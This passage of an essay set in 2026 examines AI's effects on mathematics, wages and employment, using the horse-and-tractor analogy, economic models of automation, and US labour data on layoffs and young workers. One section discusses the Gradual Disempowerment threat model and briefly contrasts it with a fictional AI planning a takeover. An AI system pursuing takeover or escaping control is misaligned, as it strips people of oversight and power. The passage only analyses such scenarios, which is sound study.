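Mathematicians disagree about what is left for them to do. Tim Santens, in the same collection of reactions, found the October results "almost unbelievable" and wrote that mathematics as a research discipline would have to go through a massive transformation. Sergiu Klainerman, who works on equations of this kind, had taken the opposite view two weeks before the release in his essay *AI will not make mathematicians obsolete* (Klainerman, 2026). Both wrote within weeks of the events, so these are first impressions, not considered forecasts.

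Some mathematicians objected to the companies more than to the machines. A week after the Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields Medal winners signed a declaration about a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release, saying in its statement, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done."

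The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had little patience with that sentence. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he imagined the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian clerk who sent him pages of strange new formulas. But he also wanted mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better, and above all to control the pace of AI. He knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but he expected that people who understood the new ideas would find uses for them. He gave this as one more reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people are happy to leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well.

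That exception is the weak point in most accounts of the mathematician's future. Once a machine can prove the theorems, what remains is choosing problems, explaining proofs and finding uses for them, and these stay human work only if AI remains worse at them or people value doing them for their own sake.

### Paying for the player and paying for the result

Go players kept their audience because spectators want to see what a person can do under pressure against another person, not just good moves. Anyone can now get better moves than Shin Jin-seo's from a free program, but this doesn't spoil the human contest, just as motorcycles don't spoil foot races. The programs have even improved the human game, since professionals now play better and try more new ideas.

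Being slower than a machine hardly matters to a Go professional, but a mathematician can lose a whole result that way. Once a theorem has been proved, anyone can use it without caring who proved it. A person who proves the same theorem a month later has produced much less of value, unless the new proof is clearer.

Mathematicians also have some protection against displacement. Universities pay most of them to teach as well as do research, and many people want to understand mathematics, not just know which statements are true. There is no evidence so far that AI has put mathematicians out of work. But AI has taken over much of the work that used to earn them a reputation, and young researchers need a reputation to get a permanent post.

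Work that customers value only for its output has neither kind of protection. A firm that orders a translation, a set of accounts or a piece of software does not want to watch someone produce it, and usually does not want to understand how it was done. Even in fields like Go, where people still want to watch humans, that demand supports few people because spectators mostly want to watch the best. Mathematics is the closer comparison. Within about five months, AI went from giving mathematicians marginal help to producing hundreds of results in a day. How long people who do work valued only for its output have to adapt depends on how soon AI can do the whole job reliably and how easily a customer can check the result, and their pay will then depend on what the machine costs.

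## The working horse and the future of wages

Farmers kept horses to pull loads and equipment, and stopped keeping them once machines could do the same work for less. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and had fallen below 3 million by 1960, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). Horses alone had peaked in 1915, at 21.4 million. The average farm horse was worth about $84 at the start of 1939, down from $106 in 1910–14, according to *1938* (2013), an online copy of a much older account.

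Tractors took about four decades to replace horses and mules on farms. Tractors supplied 11% of the pulling power in 1920, 40% in 1930, 65% in 1940 and 97% in 1960. The first petrol tractors were huge and could plough a field but not work between rows of growing crops. A model introduced in 1924 could do both, and rubber tyres later made tractors better at hauling. Even so, 53% of farms in 1940 had horses or mules and no tractor, while fewer than 5% had a tractor and no horses or mules. Counting farms could therefore have hidden how far tractors had already replaced animals as a source of power.

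Earlier machines had created work for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives the example of the railway between Liverpool and Manchester, which cut daily coaches on that route from 29 to one within three years. But railways also brought far more goods and passengers to stations, and horses had to carry them the rest of the way. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The petrol engine had the opposite effect because it eventually did almost everything a horse could do.

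Tractors displaced working horses, which is step 5 of Hawking's argument, without AI-style self-improvement or any explosion. People improved the tractors, one part at a time.

### What the comparison leaves out

The economist and Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief began comparing workers to horses in the 1960s. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief (1983) predicted that people's role in production would decrease "just as the role of horses in agricultural production decreased". Unemployment in the United States had passed 10% the year before, and the prediction seemed plausible. Unemployment then fell, and most economists came to reject the analogy. The failed forecast shows that computers had so far affected people more as railways affected horses, by increasing demand for their work, than as tractors did, by replacing them. It doesn't rule out a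 machine that could replace human workers in the same way.

Leontief himself had pointed out the analogy's main weakness. "Human beings are not horses; they can reason," he wrote in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), adding that in a democracy they can also vote. He wanted them to vote for a shorter working week, with public support for family incomes. The working week in American manufacturing had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, then stopped getting shorter. Pay rose while hours fell, so workers had taken part of the benefit of machines as leisure.

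Unlike horses, people can also own property, including the machines that replace them and shares in the companies that make those machines. Farmers controlled how many horses were born, so the horse population could shrink with demand. The number of people does not adjust to employers' needs in that way.

Another common objection is that people are customers, and businesses would have nobody to sell to if nobody had wages. This is weaker than it sounds, because buyers don't have to be workers. The owners of machines can spend their income on houses, rockets or more machines, and an economy can keep growing on that spending while most people have little to spend.

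### How a machine limits a wage

Suppose an AI system can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work equally well for $2 of computing. No employer will then pay a bookkeeper more than $2 for that hour. If the cost of computing halves, so does this wage ceiling. Chan and colleagues found that the price of a given level of language model performance had fallen by a factor of at least nine each year. A ninefold fall would lower the ceiling from $2 to about 22 cents in twelve months.

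The $2 has to include everything the employer pays to use the machine. If someone earning $50 an hour must spend six minutes checking the result, an hour of the machine's work costs $7, and cheaper computing cannot bring that below $5. Work that is hard to check therefore has some protection even after a machine can do it.

The ceiling is the amount of compute the work needs multiplied by the price of that compute. Better software reduces the amount. More chips lower the price, while strong demand for chips raises it.

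A lower wage in dollars does not always mean a lower standard of living, because cheap machine labour also makes goods cheaper. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, partly because tractors were replacing the horses that ate it. This made horses cheaper to keep, but farmers continued to replace them. A horse also needed shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time, and tractors did little to make those cheaper. For people, the equivalent is probably housing, because computing cannot produce more land in a city.

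### Restrepo's economy without bottlenecks

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks where wages end up if this process runs to its conclusion. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale University and sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic. His model assumes that the economy develops *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. He defines AGI as the ability to do every kind of useful work, including physical work through machines, with some finite amount of compute.

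Restrepo divides work into two types. *Bottleneck* work, such as producing energy and food, must expand for the economy to keep growing. *Supplementary* work, which might include hospitality and the arts, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. He proves that machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. They may leave some supplementary work entirely to people.

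If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to reproduce everything people do, and A is the output from one unit of compute. People and machines now simply add up. Today, by contrast, more machines usually make each worker more valuable.

Let A be 1 and H be 100. With 100 units of compute, output is 200 and workers receive 50% of it. With 900 units, output is 1,000 and they receive 10%. With 9,900 units, output is 10,000 and they receive 1%. Total wages are 100 in every case, and labour's share of income falls towards zero because the income from compute grows.

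Supplementary work doesn't protect workers from low wages. If their pay rose above the cost of the compute that could replace them, employers would use the compute.

In this model, more efficient software need not push real wages towards zero. If every kind of work needed half as much compute, each unit of compute would produce twice as much, and the two effects on wages would cancel. Workers would lose out if the compute needed for their jobs fell faster than average.

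Restrepo also argues that AGI cannot reduce total wages. Suppose 1% of workers moved to a zone without AGI, where they worked as they did before. If they could produce more there than they earn outside, moving them would raise total output, which cannot happen in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently. So workers as a group must earn at least as much outside the zone as they did before AGI. The argument covers only total wages, so some skills can still lose most of their value.

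The argument also holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in the zone would need land and energy, and might have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo replies that combined income from wages and land would still rise, but wages alone could fall, leaving people who own no land worse off.

### Korinek and Suh's race

Korinek and Suh (2024) reach a more pessimistic result for wages in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. Their model splits all work into small tasks, ranked by how much computing each one takes. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises each year. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one is worth little without more of the others.

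In this model, the future of wages depends largely on whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. If they do, machines can eventually do every task and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. If difficulty has no limit, some work always remains for people, and wages can rise forever if enough of it is very hard.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | rise roughly in line with output |
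| Baseline AGI | all tasks within 20 years | rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | all tasks within 5 years | collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Output grows by about 2% a year under business as usual. In the baseline AGI scenario, its growth eventually reaches 18% a year, long after wages have stopped growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero, as it does in Restrepo's model.

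In the model, wages collapse before full automation because automation outpaces investment in new machines. When machines take over a task, its workers move to the remaining tasks and compete with the people already there, which lowers wages. Building more machines raises wages, because more output from the automated tasks makes human work more valuable. The simulations start with machines doing 61% of tasks. If companies built no more machines, the equations imply that wages would be 17% lower once machines could do 70% of tasks, and 64% lower at 82%. At that point labour is no longer scarce, and further automation cannot lower wages further.

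Restrepo's guarantee holds even in this collapse, because the two models compare wages with different starting points. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute at all. Korinek and Suh start with workers whose labour is worth so much because they already have plenty of machines to work with. After the collapse, these workers earn exactly what they would have produced with no machines. The guarantee would therefore allow wages to fall by almost two-thirds from where they begin in Korinek and Suh's model.

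Korinek and Suh also add an automated research sector, which is the closest their model comes to step 2, the acceleration. Technology then improves so fast that wages eventually rise rapidly, even as labour's share keeps shrinking. Adding a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, holds wages back. If it accounts for only 10% of production, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to operate but do not model them together, so the long-run direction of wages remains open. Restrepo's model also automates science, but it produces steady growth and no explosion because he assumes that the supply of compute grows at a steady rate.

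### If computing stays scarce

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith (2024) argues that human jobs can survive AI because of *comparative advantage*, the principle that someone who is worse at everything can still be worth employing. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on law. As Econlib summarizes the reasoning, people have limited time and AI has limited compute, so each should do the work for which it gives up the least.

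The principle works by raising the wage ceiling. Suppose an AI needs 100 units of compute to do an hour of bookkeeping. At 2 cents a unit, a bookkeeper can charge at most $2 an hour. If drug companies will pay 50 cents a unit for all the compute they can get, replacing a bookkeeper means giving up $50 worth of drug research, so the ceiling rises to $50. Better AI could therefore raise a bookkeeper's pay by finding more valuable uses for the chips.

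Horses had a comparative advantage too. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes a horse that can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor that can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs an acre, the tractor is free to haul another 10 ton-miles. At 10 cents a ton-mile, that extra hauling earns the owner $1. But if the horse costs $1.50 a day to keep, the owner is better off without it. Comparative advantage ensures that the horse can do something useful, but doesn't ensure that the work will cover its keep.

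This reply fails when compute becomes plentiful enough that the ceiling falls below what a person needs to live on. It can also fail if data centres bid up the price of land and energy, which people also need. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a response to Smith, objects that the principle depends on simplifying assumptions that break down when AI is very capable. Smith later reposted his essay and clarified that well-paid human jobs are possible but not guaranteed (*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*).

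Estimates of how much compute it takes to do a person's work differ enormously, so nobody knows how long compute would stay scarce. Restrepo cites figures of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and 10²¹ for all the world's computers. That is enough for 1,000 to 100,000 brains, which would leave human workers in great demand. Chan and colleagues based their estimate on the text that models produce and concluded that OpenAI's computers alone could run about 20 million artificial researchers. If their method is closer to the truth, scarcity would protect human workers much less.

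### If people do the part that holds up the rest

When machines take over most of a job, the remaining part can become more valuable. Suppose an engineering project takes ten hours at $50 an hour and costs $500. AI then does nine of those hours for $1 each. The engineer now spends one hour on each project and can offer it for $59 at the old hourly rate. If clients want more than ten times as many projects at that price, engineers are in short supply and their pay rises. If demand grows by less than that, some engineers lose their jobs or all of them accept lower pay. Horses benefited in the same way when railways took over long journeys and left them the short ones.

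Workers can lose the gains from partial automation once a machine can also do the rest of their job. Restrepo finds that if chips are scarce, pay does not fall suddenly when AI takes on the last task a group of workers can do. Their pay then follows the cost of the compute that could replace them. If chips are plentiful, automating that task cuts their pay at once, because they had earned a premium for being the only ones able to do it. Wages in an occupation might therefore peak shortly before they drop, so current salaries could draw people into careers where pay is about to fall.

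The premium can disappear even earlier if too many people move into the remaining work. If AI automated most office jobs at once, electricians might be in demand to build data centres, but a few million former office workers might also retrain as electricians. In Korinek and Suh's scenario of a burst of automation, wages collapse while plenty of tasks still need people.

### If customers want a person

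Some customers want a human to do the work, just as Go spectators want to watch human players. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society keeps for people even though machines could do it, and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In their model, wages keep growing if there are enough of these jobs, even when full automation is technically possible.

They see two ways this could fail. A machine might become so much better than a person that insisting on a person seems wrong. For example, defendants might demand AI judges if they were demonstrably fairer than human ones. Or customers might become unable to tell a person from a robot. Restrepo doubts that the human touch is worth as much as people think. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked that touch. His example is persuasive for medicine,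 where patients mainly want to get well, but less so for work like singing at weddings.

The number of jobs that require a human may be a bigger problem. Racing, riding and other recreation still employ horses because there is no substitute, and Olmstead and Rhode put the number of horses and similar animals in the United States in 1999 at 5.3 million, almost all of them for recreation. That is about a fifth of the number on farms in 1918, even though the country had become much larger and richer. People can offer more kinds of company than horses can, so the share of humans who keep such work could be far higher. But their customers would need an income to pay them, and if most of those customers were machine owners, a large part of the population would depend on the tastes of a small part.

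### Why speed matters even if wages recover

In Korinek and Suh's scenario of a burst of automation, wages start to recover around year 9. A worker who loses an income in year 2 still has to pay rent in year 3, and a 55-year-old may never work again, even though an economist comparing year 0 with year 30 might conclude that things turned out well.

Slow change can happen largely through retirement. If a career lasts 40 years, about 2.5% of the workers in an occupation retire each year. Over the four decades that tractors took to replace horses, an occupation could therefore disappear without anyone losing a job, provided that young people stopped entering it. If the same occupation shrank by 90% in five years, only about an eighth of its workers would retire in that time. The others who left would need another job or another source of income. This is the economic version of step 3, people's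 inability to adapt in time.

Restrepo finds that wages depend on how AGI arrives as well as how fast. If AI learns new kinds of work faster than companies can build the chips to run it, the shortage of compute makes automation spread gradually. Wages in some trades fall for a time, but total wages keep rising. If chips are plentiful and AI's skills are the limit, each advance can automate a whole line of work almost at once and abruptly cut the wages of the people who did it.

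A software-driven intelligence explosion could lead to either the gradual or the abrupt route. AI would gain new skills while the number of chips stayed the same, which suggests the gradual route. But better software also reduces the compute each job needs, which has the same effect as building more chips. If that happened fast enough, workers would face the abrupt route even if nobody built another data centre.

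Slowing automation can protect wages, but it reduces output. Korinek and Suh simulated a government that limits automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In the baseline AGI scenario, the government doesn't need to intervene until year 14. After that it holds automation back, and wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The country loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all the output it could have had. Letting the machines work and sharing what they produce would probably sacrifice less, if the government could be relied on to share it.

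### Who owns the machines

Hawking said in 2015 that everyone could live in luxury if people shared the wealth that machines produced, but that most people could end up miserably poor if the machines' owners prevented that.

Under Restrepo's equation, the same technology and wages can leave people with very different incomes, depending on who owns the compute. Suppose output is 10,000 and total wages are 100, split equally among 100 people. If everyone owns an equal share of the compute, each person's income is 100. If one person owns all of it, that person receives 9,901 and everyone else receives 1.

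A modest tax would change the second one. Taking 10% of the income from compute and dividing it equally would give each person another 9.9. Those who own nothing would then have almost eleven times what they earn from work, and the owner would still have about 8,921. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. Both require a government that is able to tax the owners and remains willing to, even though they may lobby against it or move their computers abroad.

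### Losing influence without any AI escaping

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives a reason to doubt that governments would stay willing to support people whose work AI had replaced. States and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people's work. A government that depends on income tax needs a working population, and one that relies on human soldiers and officials needs them to follow orders. Workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire. If AI does these jobs and taxes on AI companies fund the state, people can still refuse to cooperate, but their refusal puts little pressure on the government.

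Humans can lose control without any AI system escaping or planning a takeover the way Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. Companies replace workers and then managers because their competitors do. Officials rely on AI to draft laws and advise on which ones to pass. AI comes to provide much of people's culture and even their companionship. Each decision may be reasonable on its own, but together they leave institutions that no longer respond to people, and people cannot reverse the process. In this scenario displacement causes the loss of control, whereas in Hawking's argument the loss of control comes first.

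*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing. Even if nobody earned a wage, capital owners would still receive a large income, so humans would keep their economic power. This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose out, but the post also says that only a small fraction of people would own that capital. For everyone else, losing influence to a few rich owners might feel much like losing it to machines. Ownership can also become a formality. The British government acts in the King's name, but the King does not choose its policies, and shareholders who understand nothing about an AI-run company might have just as little say in it.

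People might avoid this by asking AI systems that are loyal to them what is going wrong and how to stop it. Such advice would help if people didn't understand the problem, but it would help less if everyone could see it and any company or country that stopped first would fall too far behind its rivals.

The paper's economic argument also depends on which model of automation is right. Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that the paper's only chart follows Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario. In their business-as-usual scenario, human work has no maximum difficulty, and people keep their share of income, at least at first. People would then also keep the bargaining power that comes with that share.

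The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios describe a society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. He says their feedback loops only make things worse, whereas real societies notice what is happening, argue about it and fight back. He thinks the greatest disruption could come before the technology does, from people reacting to what they expect it to do. He calls such a disruption a "social singularity".

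History partly supports Jedlička's objection, since workers have often resisted machines, as the Luddites did when they wrecked knitting machines in Nottingham more than two centuries ago. But workers need leverage to resist effectively. Dockers who do nearly all the work in a port can close it by walking out, while a few dozen supervisors in an automated port may not be able to. The objection is strongest if people react while employers still need them, when they could use their votes and their ability to strike to secure a share of the machines' income. A gradual change gives them more time to do this, but it may also lack a single shock that makes them act. Whether they act in time depends largely on how early the change shows up in hiring and pay.

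## The US labour market, 2023 to 2026: how much disruption has come

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). That period began in May 2026 and ends in May 2030.

In November 2026 unemployment was 4.0%. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so a rise to even the lower figure of 10% would put roughly 10 million more people out of work. Amodei repeated the warning in January 2026. In July Peter McCrory, head of economics at Amodei's company, argued that AI had not materially raised US unemployment (Fortune, 2026). Both may be right, since McCrory was describing the past and Amodei the next few years. Amodei also said only that this "could" happen, so even low unemployment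 in 2030 would not strictly refute him.

The rest of November's jobs report was weaker than the unemployment rate. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and revisions took another 78,000 off the figures for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment fell from 4.1% to 4% because people stopped looking for work and were no longer counted. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 in a month and by 1 million in a year. Hourly pay rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%.

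Little of this seems to have been caused by AI. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transport and warehousing 13,000 and government 12,000, and most of those are not the office jobs Amodei had in mind. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to high interest rates and inflation. One economist quoted by Rainey called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that employers had run out of people to hire.

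### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month.

Goldman counts a layoff if a company announces it and names AI as the reason. Such an announcement does not establish that an AI system now does the work. A company that hired too many people or is losing customers may prefer to blame AI because doing so makes it look modern. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that before December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs that companies said they were cutting because of it.

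People can also lose their jobs because of AI that cannot do their work. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced job cuts, said in April that the money for those roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs. A company that spends heavily on computing may pay for it by employing fewer people.

The count misses jobs lost when a company freezes hiring or lets a team shrink as people leave, because there are no layoffs to announce. The true number of jobs lost to AI could therefore be higher or lower than 208,000.

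Challenger's monthly figures also vary too much to track what AI can do. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. In November the figure rose to 20,992, according to the Chinese finance site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The totals depend on when a few large employers announce their plans, some of which extend years ahead. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to cut its product-supply staff by 20% to 30% by 2030 through automation.

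Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that job cuts blamed on AI were 160% higher in the first 11 months of 2026 than a year earlier, while announced cuts of all kinds were down 41%. Some of the increase may therefore be a change in how companies explain cuts they would have made anyway. But one sign of a real spread is that consumer-goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were citing AI in November.

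AI has also created work. Goldman estimates that construction jobs exposed to data centres have risen 319,000 above the broader construction trend since 2022. Subtracting the 208,000 from this figure would not give AI's net effect on jobs, because the 208,000 is a total of announcements and Goldman's figure is an estimated departure from a trend. The construction work also ends when the buildings are finished.

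As of June 2026, Goldman estimated that AI was reducing employment in the industries it affects by a net 11,000 jobs a month. At that rate, AI would take about 75 years to eliminate 10 million jobs. Doing so by May 2030 would require a rate more than 20 times as high.

### Beginners in exposed jobs

Payroll records can show hiring freezes that layoff counts miss. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used data from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to the less exposed ones, after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms.

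*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, updated August 2026) tracks 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of firms. It sorts occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three.

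For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end. If those jobs had kept pace with other jobs, there would have been 110. The shortfall is therefore 19%, up from 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

This gap opened because employers hired fewer beginners, not because they dismissed more. They paid new hires about as well as before. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use it to help them do the tasks themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing textbook knowledge, which is most of what beginners have to offer, than what people learn from experience.

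A loss this large among beginners barely shows in the totals. People aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of employees in the data, and a little over half of them started out in exposed jobs. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, it would be only about 1% of all jobs at these firms. Total employment there rose by 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by 4%.

### Other suspects

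The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Economists at Google argued that the rate rises explained the fall in hiring, and other critics blamed earlier over-hiring by technology companies or remote work, according to Fortune (2026).

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested each of these by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. For young workers, the gap in employment growth is 17.9 percentage points. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates reduces it only to 17.8. This is less surprising given that construction is among the occupations that higher rates hurt most and AI affects least. But the sensitivity measure is based on rate changes before 2020, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

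Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference either, and adjusting for remote work narrows the gap only to about 15 points. Over-hiring during the pandemic explains more of the decline since 2020. By mid-2020, employment in the most exposed occupations had risen 13 points above its usual level relative to the least exposed ones. It then fell 30 points. The first 13 reversed the earlier rise, and the other 17 came after November 2022, over more than three years.

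Education is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the gap, to about 9 points. Graduates may be struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be affecting them because it is best at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

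The gap is also much smaller in a large national survey run by the Census Bureau, at 2 points between 2022 and 2024 compared with 13 in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, and disagree mainly on education, health and public administration. It seems likely that young people are losing ground in office work and that the 19% figure exaggerates the problem for the economy as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

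The US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring may account for part of the gap. AI may well account for less than half of the gap, since even if Goldman's estimate of 11,000 jobs a month had held since April 2023, the total would be under 500,000.

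### The graduates of 2026

Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, worried that unemployment among 2026's new graduates could be the highest in years, even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu (2026) checked this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They looked at people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree was a bachelor's and who were no longer studying.

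Unemployment among recent graduates is normally almost two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, because a new class is looking for work. So Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without a degree. Either comparison should reveal a problem specific to new graduates.

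Fairlie and Wu found no spike and no significant rise relative to either group. The official figures would exclude any graduates who had given up searching, so Fairlie and Wu also counted people who said they wanted a job but were not looking for one. This added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but the summer of 2026 still did not stand out.

This is good evidence against a crisis among graduates, but weaker evidence against a modest effect. The survey reaches few people in any narrow group, so it could miss a small rise. If AI had already begun to hurt graduates in 2024 or 2025, comparing 2026 with those years would also understate the harm.

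The two studies can both be right, because they measure different things. A graduate who cannot find a programming job and works in a café instead is missing from the exposed occupations in the ADP data, but is not unemployed. That graduate may still earn less for years, which the unemployment rate does not measure.

### Why capable AI has changed so little so far

By late 2026 AI had solved famous mathematical problems and was writing most of Anthropic's code, yet only 25.0% of US workplaces were using it. That figure includes workplaces that used AI only to write advertisements. Another 28.2% expected to start using it within six months. Use was above 60% in computing and publishing. Growth had slowed among the smallest businesses, but overall adoption was still rising and was 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier.

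Errors also slow the replacement of workers by AI. Suppose an insurance claim takes 20 steps and an AI system gets each one right 98% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will get only about two claims in three fully right. Nobody knows which third is wrong, so a person has to check them all. If the system improves to 99.9% per step, it gets 98 claims in 100 right, and the insurer may need far fewer people to check them. An improvement of less than two percentage points per step could therefore affect employment much more than all the improvements before it.

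Most jobs also combine many tasks. If AI takes over a third of a paralegal's work, the law firm still needs someone to do the rest, and it may give that person more cases. A firm with nine paralegals could eventually manage with six, most easily by not replacing the next three who leave. This would match the pattern in the ADP data, with less hiring and no wave of dismissals. David Autor and Neil Thompson, whose work Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, add that the effect on pay depends on which tasks AI takes over. Pay may rise if AI takes the routine tasks, because the remaining work requires more expertise, and may fall if it takes the expert tasks, because more people can do what remains.

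Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that employers have been slow both to hire and to dismiss people, and that Goldman expects this to last another year. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (Berger, 2026), the labour economist Guy Berger predicts that AI will change the work within jobs more than it eliminates jobs. He expects the whole change to take years and probably decades, though particular occupations may change quickly. He is reasonably confident that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment.

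### How long workers took to adjust to Chinese imports

Berger's forecast assumes that people will have time to move. American factory workers had more time than Amodei's forecast allows, and many of them never recovered. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its exports undercut American makers of furniture, clothing, toys and electronics. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared areas where industries competed with Chinese goods to areas where they mostly did not. They found that in the exposed areas, wages and labour force participation stayed low and unemployment stayed high for at least ten years after the shock began.

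Import competition stopped growing around 2010, but in a 2021 follow-up the same economists found that employment rates and incomes in the exposed areas were still depressed in 2019. The total number of jobs in those areas eventually recovered. Autor and four colleagues reported in 2025 that this was largely because people who had been below working age when the shock hit took jobs in services such as health care, education and retail.

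The shock was also much smaller than the one Amodei described. A related study estimated the losses at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, or at most about 200,000 a year. Adding 10 million people to the unemployed over five years would mean 2 million a year.

Office workers might adjust more easily than factory workers did, because many live in large cities with many kinds of employer, whereas a furniture town might have few employers outside that industry. But a laid-off furniture maker could retrain for an office job, while AI might affect several of the other jobs open to a displaced office worker at the same time. Goldman has found that displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a job, and that those aged 35 and over are hit hardest (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). That delay is mild by comparison, and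 it occurred in a labour market with very low unemployment.

An intelligence explosion would leave workers much less time to adapt. If AI research sped up tenfold, as Chan and colleagues calculated it might, AI would progress as much in two years as it would in 20 at today's pace. Someone who spent those two years retraining might find that the job they had trained for no longer needed a person.

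Even if AI laboratories moved ten times as fast, workplaces would not speed up as much. Better AI would shorten some delays in adoption, since a more reliable system needs less checking and a more capable one could learn a company's software by itself. It would do little to speed up changes to licensing rules, court cases or hospital procurement. Employment would therefore probably respond late, then fall abruptly in some occupations.

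The employment data are strong evidence that AI has not yet severely disrupted the US labour market. They reflect the effects of AI that mostly does parts of jobs, in a minority of workplaces, so they cannot show whether self-improving AI will outpace and displace humans. They are evidence about step 5 of Hawking's argument at today's level of AI, not about steps 1 and 2.

If the disruption were becoming severe, the shortfall would spread from beginners to experienced workers, and employers would start dismissing people as well as hiring fewer. The ADP data show neither so far. But a study of California unemployment claims, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found suggestive evidence that college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI were already losing their jobs at a higher rate.

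## The 2026 proposals to slow the loop

People who build AI began asking for ways to slow it down while US unemployment was still low. They and other researchers published four main proposals between June and November 2026, and each shows how much of Hawking's argument its authors accepted.

### From an option to a speed limit

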